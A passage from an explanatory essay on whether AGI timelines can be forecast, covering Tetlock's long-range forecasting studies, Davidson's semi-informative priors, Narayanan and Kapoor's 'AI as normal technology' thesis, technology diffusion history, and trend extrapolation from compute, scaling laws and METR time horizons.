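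The example requires a trillion forecasts because it sets the minimum at 1%. If the second forecaster never gives a probability below 10%, Narayanan and Kapoor's own formula gives about a million forecasts with the Brier score, or ten thousand with the logarithmic score. That is still far more than most people will ever make, so the argument still holds, but it is stronger against a claimed risk of one in a thousand than against a claimed risk of one in ten.

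A reader raised a better objection in the comments below the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it's unclear how they can be so sure which policies raise it. They argue that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof, which is a respectable political principle but not evidence that the risk is low. They also recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader sensibly adds that these policies should also do good if the risk is high.

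Citing the essay to show that AI's long-run development is unknowable overstates its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasting AI milestones, such as scores on particular tests or effects on the economy, is achievable and useful, because these events are neither unique nor rare and forecasters can build a track record on them. They agreed with a forecast on the website Metaculus that gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but thought it meant little because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

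### Tetlock and the five-year limit

People who doubt long-range forecasts often cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 specialists in politics and economics and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He mostly asked about events one, three or five years away, such as whether a ruling party would keep its majority or whether economic growth would speed up. The specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields or simple rules based on how often such events happen. Their predictions were less accurate for more distant events.

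Ten years later, in *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out". Many readers took this to mean that forecasts are worthless beyond five years. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) examined the claim about declining accuracy for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know how far to trust its own predictions. Muehlhauser found that accuracy had fallen towards chance, but by less than the claim had led him to expect. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) later stated that the 2005 book had not shown forecasting to be futile beyond three or five years, because it had no data that directly tested this.

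Tetlock's next project, the Good Judgment Project, mostly asked about events one to six months away. Some questions ran for longer, and Muehlhauser reproduces an unpublished graph of forecasters' accuracy at different times before a question closed. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and about as well as they did 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser says this is at least compatible with their accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, although nobody can know from these data.

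Graphs like this are easy to misread. A commenter in *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, an online discussion of Muehlhauser's review, gives the example of a question about whether a large earthquake will strike a region within a year. Suppose the chance is the same every day and nobody can make a better forecast than that. Forecasters will still become more accurate as the closing date approaches, because most of the year is over and they know whether an earthquake has already happened. The graph would seem to show that forecasters are worse at predicting more distant events, although they predict a day next week no better than a day next year.

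### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

The most direct evidence on long-range forecasting comes from a small side project by Tetlock. In 1988 and 1997 he asked people for the probability that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whether countries' borders would change or regions would break away. He could not score the last answers until 2022.

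Tetlock and colleagues chose topics that forecasters would have a reasonable chance of predicting. They reasoned that nobody could name the American president 25 years ahead, but that borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly and for partly understood reasons. They left out countries like Iceland, which would have made the task too easy. Within 25 years, the answer turned out to be "yes" for 5 of the 42 questions about nuclear weapons and 9 of the 40 about borders and secession.

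The follow-up paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), measures how well forecasters distinguished places where an event happened from places where it didn't. For example, if one country became a nuclear power and another did not, the score is the chance that a forecaster gave the higher probability to the country that did. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

| Topic and forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
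|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, other forecasters | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders and secession, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

These results are hard to reconcile with a general five-year limit. Everyone beat chance by a wide margin even at 25 years, and the nuclear specialists were hardly less accurate on longer-range forecasts. On average, they gave Pakistan, North Korea and India a 71% to 75% chance of going nuclear within 25 years, and all three did. They gave Taiwan 1% and Japan 5%. On questions about borders, however, specialists did no better than anyone else, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast with time.

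Tetlock and colleagues admit that the study is small. It had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, of whom only 4 and 11 counted as nuclear specialists. They answered quickly, on a scale that forced them to round any probability below 10% up or down, so 65% of their answers were zero. The successes on nuclear weapons come from only three countries. Luck also matters. The specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of building a bomb, and their advantage would have disappeared if Iran had built one and prompted others in the region to do the same.

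The difference between the two topics probably matters more for AI than the overall scores. Daniel Treisman, a political scientist who commented on the study, suggested that long-range forecasting works where causes are regular. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists can check who has them. Borders change for too many unrelated reasons to be forecast in this way. Like nuclear weapons, AGI takes expensive equipment and a small number of determined organisations, which outsiders can watch. But several countries had already built nuclear weapons by 1988, so specialists knew what it took. Nobody knows what it takes to build AGI, and researchers disagree about whether it needs new ideas or mainly more computing power. The study therefore refutes the claim that nobody can foresee anything 25 years ahead, but it doesn't show that anyone can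 foresee AGI.

### Old forecasts about technology

Forecasts about technology should be a closer comparison for AI forecasts than forecasts about borders are. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) cites Carie Mullins's 2012 review of technology forecasts, which found that short-term forecasts generally did better than long-term ones, and that quantitative forecasts did better than qualitative ones.

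Mullins was also a co-author of *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the length of time it covered made a statistically significant difference. Long-term forecasts even seemed to do worse than random guesses. However, forecasters were as likely to predict a technology's arrival too late as too early, and they did better on computers and robots than on other technologies, though the data did not show why. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

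Other studies found long-range forecasts to be more accurate. Albright (2002) reviewed forecasts made in 1967 and judged about 80% of those on computers and communication correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He attributes the difference to steady trends in computing that were already visible in 1967. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, checked predictions from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020. Experts rated the predictions' average accuracy at 0.76 out of 1.

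Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate long-range forecasts have been and concluded that we can learn very little from the old ones. Many are too vague to judge. For example, one forecast from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a program that beats everyone at chess would count, or one that does well on IQ tests and nothing else. Other forecasts are precise, but no one kept the figures needed to check them.

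Besides being vague, the forecasts rarely included a confidence level, so a forecaster who was right half the time might have been well calibrated or wildly overconfident. Forecasters also often had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their accuracy. And without a simple rule for comparison, a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser lists all three studies among those with many such problems, and he is not convinced by how Fye and colleagues estimated the success rate of random guessing. So neither the worse-than-random result nor the 0.76 should carry much weight.

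Some of the precise forecasts he collected were still close. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual level was about 370. Both would have been accurate enough to be useful to a planner, and both concerned quantities that change gradually. The 1964 forecasters who wrote about high-IQ machines had no such quantity to work with.

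The record of forecasting outside AI supports a modest version of the claim that nobody can know. Forecasts usually become less accurate as they reach further ahead, steeply on some subjects and slightly on others. The record doesn't support a fixed limit of five years or any other number.

### Why ignorance can't support "not soon"

Not knowing when AGI will arrive is no reason to treat it as far off. To work out what ignorance implies, one can ask what probability someone who knew almost nothing should give to AGI arriving by a given date.

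The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the past $N$ days. He treated every possible chance of a sunrise, from 0 to 1, as equally likely at the start. His rule then gives a probability of $(N+1)/(N+2)$. If an event has failed to happen in each of the past $n$ years, the same rule gives a probability of $1/(n+2)$ that it will happen next year, which shrinks as $n$ grows but never reaches zero.

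Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, adapted this rule to AGI, which he defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field. Each year she hears only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has yet built AGI.

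Laplace's rule gives silly answers here. As Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out, the scientists at Dartmouth would, under this rule, have had a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson therefore lets the user choose the chance of success in the first year, $1/m$. Laplace's rule is the case where $m = 2$. In the simplest version of Davidson's model, the chance of success in the next year after $n$ years of failure is $1/(n+m)$.

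To get the chance of success within the next $k$ years, first work out the chance of failing in all of them:

$$\frac{n+m-1}{n+m}\times\frac{n+m}{n+m+1}\times\cdots\times\frac{n+m+k-2}{n+m+k-1}=\frac{n+m-1}{n+m+k-1}$$

Each denominator cancels with the next numerator, which leaves only the first numerator and the last denominator. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

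$$P(\text{success within } k \text{ years})=\frac{k}{n+m+k-1}$$

Seventy years have passed since 1956, so $n = 70$. The table shows what the formula gives for the next 10 and 50 years.

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 41% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 23% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

None of these figures is zero, and they differ by a factor of more than ten. They depend mostly on the choice of $m$, which can't be derived from ignorance alone. Davidson chose it using reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and inventions that transformed work and society. He favoured a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and admitted that the choice was highly subjective.

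He also questioned whether calendar years are the right unit. If progress depends on the number of researchers or the amount of computing power, a decade in which these grow quickly contains more attempts than one in which they grow slowly. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020, was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research effort and 15% when he counted computing power. His overall estimate was about 8%, after giving some initial weight to the possibility that AGI can't be built. Other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

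The model deliberately leaves out most of what people know, including what AI systems can do, so someone who believes that AGI is close, or that present methods can't lead to it, has reason to depart from the model's result. It also assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, which is probably false. Davidson presents the result only as a starting point, to be revised in light of other evidence.

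Even so, seventy years of failure prove little under the model. If the chance of achieving AGI was 1 in 300 in the first year, it is still 1 in 370 now. Someone who thought at the start that AGI would probably take about three centuries should not be surprised that it hasn't arrived, or be much more pessimistic about the next decade than about the first.

Under this model, an author who counts calendar years can put the chance of AGI within ten years below 1% only if $m$ is more than about 920, which amounts to having expected in 1956 that AGI would probably take more than nine centuries. An author who rejects that assumption could still reach 1% by arguing that AGI is almost certainly impossible, or that present methods are nowhere near it, but would then be claiming to know something about AI.

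People who expect AGI soon can't justify their confidence by ignorance either. To put the chance at 50%, they need evidence about AI itself. Laplace's rule, which Davidson thinks is far too generous, gives only 12% for the next ten years, and the most generous combination in his table of methods gives 28% by 2036.

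## The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments using estimates of the probability of extinction from AI, but they make a long-range forecast of their own. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, they predict that AI will transform the economy, but that this will take decades. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a technology like electricity or the internet, which changed most of society but stayed under human control.

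"AI as Normal Technology" uses the phrase "AI is normal technology" to make three claims: that today's AI is a tool, that AI will remain a tool for the foreseeable future, and that people should treat it as one, without drastic new policies. A person could easily accept the description of today's AI and reject the prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's but say they do not know what comes after it. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. They call their scenario the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

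### Four stages, each with its own speed

Narayanan and Kapoor take their mechanism from research on how innovations spread. Researchers invent a method, developers turn it into products, people start using them, and eventually organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference list an example, a measure and speed limits for each stage, roughly as follows.

| Stage | Example | How people measure it | What slows it |
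|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks, meaning standard tests of AI | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Experiments on whether users do better with the product | Unreliability, and the work of turning a model into something usable |
| Early use | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganisation, laws and social norms |

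Fast progress at one stage doesn't necessarily speed up the next. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but answering exam questions is different from the work lawyers do. A legal research tool that sometimes invents court cases is risky to use even if it does well on the exam.

Early use depends on how quickly people learn what a tool is good for and, in fields such as medicine, on evidence that it is safe. Adaptation is harder to predict because it often requires many parties to act together. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

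Proponents of this view also think that slow adoption holds back invention. Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. If so, the laboratories can't get very far ahead of their customers. *Lab vs. Life*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, mentions that an AI that became superhuman at programming might get around this limit by picking up general skills, such as planning and self-control, that let it advance quickly in other fields with little feedback. How far ahead the laboratories can get therefore depends largely on how well skills learned there transfer to messier work, and we can't settle that from the history of older technologies.

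### How factories switched to electricity

The standard example of slow diffusion is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David used it in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. Thomas Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machines about two years later. Yet by 1900 electricity supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive power in American factories, according to the economist Tim Harford, cited in *Let's not wait 50 years* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2017).

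A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft running through the building. Belts connected the shaft to the machines, so owners had to place the machines near the shaft, often on several floors. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little about how people worked.

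The big gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant redesigning factories and retraining workers, and few owners wanted to scrap a plant that still made money. Productivity surged only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first motors. By this comparison, a law firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept its old layout.

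Steam followed a similar path. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's productivity gains in Britain came only after 1830, partly because the sectors that used it were at first a small part of the economy. The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good example but would give other examples equal weight. He points out that radical new technologies did not drive the great productivity boom after the Second World War, and that the boom from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early.

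These cases are good evidence that large benefits require reorganisation, but weaker evidence about how long that reorganisation will take. More than sixty years passed between James Watt's first steam engine patent and the gains that Crafts found, compared with about forty for factory motors. Neither case shows that AI must take as long, especially since people can use it through computers and networks they already have.

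### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that this will necessarily produce a superintelligence that people can't control. They object that nobody has a way to place different species on a single scale of intelligence, as many writers do when they picture a line with mice near one end, humans further along and AI eventually far beyond them. They argue that the important quantity is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment.

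Narayanan and Kapoor argue that knowledge and tools have made humans enormously more powerful, while human brains have hardly changed. People today can alter the planet's climate, which would make them "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another of these tools, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power also shapes their approach to safety. In the scenario they want to prevent, AI becomes more capable, gains more power as a result, and then acts against people's interests. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly expect AI to gain that power, so they try to align its goals with people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent very capable AI from gaining dangerous amounts of power. They recommend familiar engineering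 methods, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.

Chess is a problem for the claim about people who use AI, because a grandmaster working with a chess program can hardly improve on its moves. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chess rewards fast calculation and most real work does not. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, chance limits how well anyone can do at these tasks, and skilled people are already close to the limit.

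Scott Alexander, a blogger, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. He answered that there is no reason to expect evolution on the African savanna to have produced the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their claim was never about unaided human brains. They think trained teams with good data and fairly simple tools can forecast almost as accurately as possible.

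The predictions are useful because evidence could count against them. But results on persuasion are easy to overinterpret. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some experiments ask people only whether they believe a claim, or whether they will give £20 to charity, which many people do willingly. They also admit that they have not decided how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration. Until they do, both sides could claim that a narrow result supports them.

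The broader comparison between AI alone and people using AI is less informative. A person who accepts every suggestion from an AI will do as well as the AI, so the AI alone can never do better than people using it. A tie would not show that the person contributed anything or that they would notice if the AI made a dangerous mistake.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor once agreed with critics who say that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms, but they came to think that concern about safety had increased lawmakers' attention to civil rights. Their main fear about policy is that measures designed for superintelligence will concentrate power in a few companies and governments, which would be harmful if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

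*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) favours resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. It gives computer security as an example. Software that finds security flaws automatically has outperformed people for years, and anyone can download it. Defenders adopted the same tools and could use them better because they had deeper access to their own systems. For biological weapons, resilience includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help even if the attacker never used AI.

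The alternative is nonproliferation, or restricting who may build or obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say this works tolerably for nuclear weapons because bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. But the basic techniques of AI are widely known, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To stop a dangerous capability from spreading, a government would have to license models and restrict those that anyone can download. Even then, a single discovery that made training cheaper could make these controls ineffective.

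This argument is stronger against permanent restrictions than against temporary ones. Training the most powerful models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which governments can control for a while. A delay of a few months could also be valuable if defenders used it to fix software, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that testing models before release could give them that time. They also concede that governments have neglected resilience, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

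The essay was partly a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) agreed that AI's economic effects had so far looked normal, but thought its dangers were abnormal because they emerge in ways that even developers don't foresee. He thought this justified keeping some products off the market. These views are consistent, because Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow economic change depends on the time organisations take to adopt a technology, and they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it.

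### What Narayanan and Kapoor have clarified since

Many readers took "normal" to mean unimportant. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said it does not mean mundane or predictable either, and that they would have preferred the title *AI as Technology* if it had made their point clearly. They expect technical progress to be easier to predict than its social effects. For example, few people foresaw how many users would treat chatbots as companions, and many predicted a wave of election manipulation that had not happened by then. They wrote that the effects of AI in three to five years are "anyone's guess", even if capabilities stop improving.

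This reverses the usual claim that nobody can know how AI will develop. It also sits a little awkwardly with their own forecast, since they are confident that the effects will come slowly while being unsure what they will be. The two positions are compatible, much as a doctor can expect a long recovery without knowing which complications will occur. But when people who worked on *AI 2027* asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look pretty much like 2025, which is a firmer prediction than "anyone's guess" suggests. (The two groups were also preparing a joint statement of what they agree on.)

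The guide reduces the thesis to the claim that a long chain of causes connects improvements in AI to their effects on society, which gives people many chances to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a very weak claim, and few of their opponents would deny it. The main disagreement is over whether those effects will take years or decades to arrive.

They have also changed how they discuss recursive self-improvement. In the guide, they said their reasoning would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. In a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but was not very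 worried about it, and argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

The qualification makes the thesis easier to defend but less useful as a reason to dismiss superintelligence. People who expect superintelligence soon usually expect it to come from this kind of self-improvement, so anyone who disagrees needs separate evidence that the self-improvement won't happen. Narayanan himself said that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, the two kinds of work that self-improvement would need most.

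### Could AI do the adapting itself?

A sufficiently capable AI might help a firm reorganise to use it, which an electric motor could not do. It might study how the firm works, write the software to connect the firm's systems and train the staff. If the AI could learn a job as a new employee does, the firm might hardly need to reorganise.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the bottlenecks are often outside the work that AI speeds up. Earlier software has already made many office tasks quick, while regulation and other constraints hold up the rest. In some fields, extra output is partly wasted. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit produce twice as many documents, the lawyers may work faster without benefiting society.

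This answer works well for hospitals and courts, where the law requires people to take responsibility for decisions. It is weaker for businesses that can change without permission. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start, and established competitors that adapt slowly may lose their customers. Diffusion could therefore take decades in medicine but only a few years in software. An average for the whole economy would then hide the faster diffusion in software, which matters most for forecasting AI itself.

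### How fast people are adopting AI

Another objection is that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted earlier technologies. In August 2024, roughly two years after the first mass-market generative AI product, about 40% of American adults were using the technology, which produces text, images and other material. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. These figures come from a survey by academic economists and count anyone who uses the technology, however rarely.

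The same economists estimated that people used generative AI for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan's slides put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The gain is a quarter of the share of hours, so the estimate assumes that AI makes people 25% more productive while they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a personal computer was expensive and a chatbot can be free, so counting users makes AI adoption look faster than counting hours or spending might.

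The share of American firms that reported using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same US Census Bureau question, according to figures published in August 2026 in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. That is quick growth, but almost four in five firms still did not report using AI. A firm counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or uses it for one small task.

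Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how much they use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

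They also criticised a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. They said growth then slowed, and that reaching 200 million took about another year. That part of the argument is weaker now, because OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. But user counts still don't show whether anyone has reorganised their work, which was their more basic point.

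The evidence supports both sides, because people have tried AI unusually quickly but most firms have been slower to use it. None of the figures shows how quickly firms would adopt a much more capable system, which might need less supervision and so be worth more to them.

### Is a system that could run a company "normal"?

Narayanan expects AI to take over much of the work people do now, possibly including many decisions of senior executives. In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum finds it odd to call this normal. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains, but it is unclear what they would move to if machines replaced brainpower too. The writer considers even the Industrial Revolution too small a comparison.

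Narayanan thinks most future jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He argues that the Industrial Revolution redefined work almost as completely, since few people before it would have recognised most modern office jobs as work.

That is a plausible account of where jobs might come from, but it doesn't show that the people in those jobs would stay in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if a person must approve every decision an AI makes, the person tends to approve them without real scrutiny, or the firm loses to less careful competitors. They would instead rely on audits, monitoring and limits on what the AI can do. A company's board controls its chief executive in a similar way, without checking each decision, because it can understand the accounts and dismiss the executive. People supervising an AI that ran a company would need the same abilities.

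## The case that AI progress can be forecast from trends

Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow change because firms and factories were slow to take up earlier technologies. Other forecasters instead plot some measure of AI's own progress against time and extend the line. They accept that nobody can predict any particular breakthrough, but argue that many breakthroughs often add up to a steady rate of improvement.

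If hundreds of teams each make small improvements, one team's bad year often coincides with another's good one, so total progress varies much less than any one team's results. Planning can also steady the rate. Chip makers treated Moore's law as a schedule and spent heavily to keep to it. As Popper's argument implies, neither averaging nor planning makes AGI much easier to forecast if it depends on one rare idea.

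### What the costs of other technologies show

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested several forecasting formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels and transistors. They fitted each formula to costs up to a given year and compared its predictions with later costs. The most accurate was Wright's law, under which a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. A version of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. The two give similar predictions because production of a successful technology often grows exponentially, so the doublings come at regular intervals.

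Brundage cited this work in 2015 when he called for similar models of AI. He warned that it can be hard to find the right measure of progress or to work out what drives it. This is harder for AI than for solar panels, which have an obvious measure, the price per watt.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

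$$y_{t+1}=y_t+\mu+n_{t+1}$$

Here $\mu$ is the drift, or average yearly change, and $n$ is a random shock whose typical size is $K$. The shocks are permanent, so a technology that has a bad year doesn't catch up later. To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, one takes the latest cost and adds $\tau$ times the average past change. If the record contains $m$ yearly changes, the expected squared error is

$$K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

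The first term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The second comes from misjudging the drift, because a small mistake in the yearly rate grows with every year of the forecast. A longer record reduces only the second term. Forecasters also have to estimate $K$ from the same data. Farmer and Lafond therefore measure the error in units of the estimated value, $\hat K$, which adds a correction:

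$$E\left[\left(\frac{\text{error}}{\hat K}\right)^2\right]=\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The correction doubles the expected squared error for a five-year record and raises it by about 12% for a twenty-year one. The table leaves out this correction and shows the typical error for a technology whose yearly shocks are about 15%. An error of 1.5 means the true cost is typically about 1.5 times the forecast, or the forecast divided by 1.5.

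| Years ahead | Five-year record | Twenty-year record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.6 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the theory on 53 technologies by making thousands of forecasts from past dates. The errors grew with time roughly as the theory implied, once they allowed for the tendency of years of fast progress to follow one another. This is strong evidence that people can forecast some technologies decades ahead and say in advance how uncertain the forecast is. But the theory assumes that the underlying rate of progress stays the same, and much of the argument about AI is over whether that rate has changed.

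### Computing power and better algorithms

Some AI forecasters extrapolate from trends in the inputs to AI development. The main input is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the most advanced models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

Developers also find algorithms that achieve the same result with less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Forecasters often multiply the growth in compute by this gain in efficiency to get "effective compute". If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, effective compute grows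 almost thirteenfold a year.

Brundage points out that faster hardware also helps improve algorithms, because it lets researchers run more experiments. A slowdown in compute could therefore slow algorithmic progress too. Compute can't grow at the present rate forever, because it would become too expensive. If the largest training run today costs a billion dollars and compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the largest run in five years would cost about 1.8 trillion dollars, unless chips get cheaper.

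### Scaling laws

Forecasters need some way to get from compute to what a model can do, and scaling laws provide part of it. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute, data and model size. With the best use of compute $C$, they found that

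$$\text{loss}\propto C^{-0.05}$$

so ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 11%. Later work changed the details, including how developers should divide compute between a larger model and more data, but also found smooth curves.

Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, its engineers accurately predicted the model's final loss. They trained smaller models, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and extended the curve relating loss to compute.

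Loss is a poor guide to particular skills, though. A developer can use a scaling law to forecast how well its next model will predict text, but not whether the model can do an accountant's job. A model that predicts text slightly better may suddenly solve a kind of problem that earlier models got wrong, or users may notice no difference. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems fairly well, but said that other abilities remained hard to predict. On one test of reasoning, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

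### Putting many tests on one scale

Other forecasters avoid this problem by extending trends in outputs, which are measurements of what models can do. A single benchmark isn't much use for this because early models score close to zero and later ones score close to 100%, after which even better models can't score much higher.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks, using a method that exam designers developed to compare students who took different papers. It gives each model an ability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$, and chooses the values that best fit

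$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they have no benchmark in common.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index, so the gap between them is weak evidence that progress is speeding up.

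The units are also arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by giving two models scores of 130 and 150, and nobody knows what score would correspond to AGI.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, uses a unit that is easier to interpret, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The paper gives OpenAI's o3 model a horizon of about 110 minutes, which means o3 has an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert that long, though it may finish them much sooner.

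To get such a figure, METR first collects tasks that people need anywhere from a second to 16 hours to finish. Nearly all involve software or research. Human experts attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where nobody succeeds, it estimates a time. The model then tries each task about eight times, as Epoch AI explains in *METR Time Horizons*. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, $t$. The curve can be written as

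$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $b$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $t=h$, the chance is one half.

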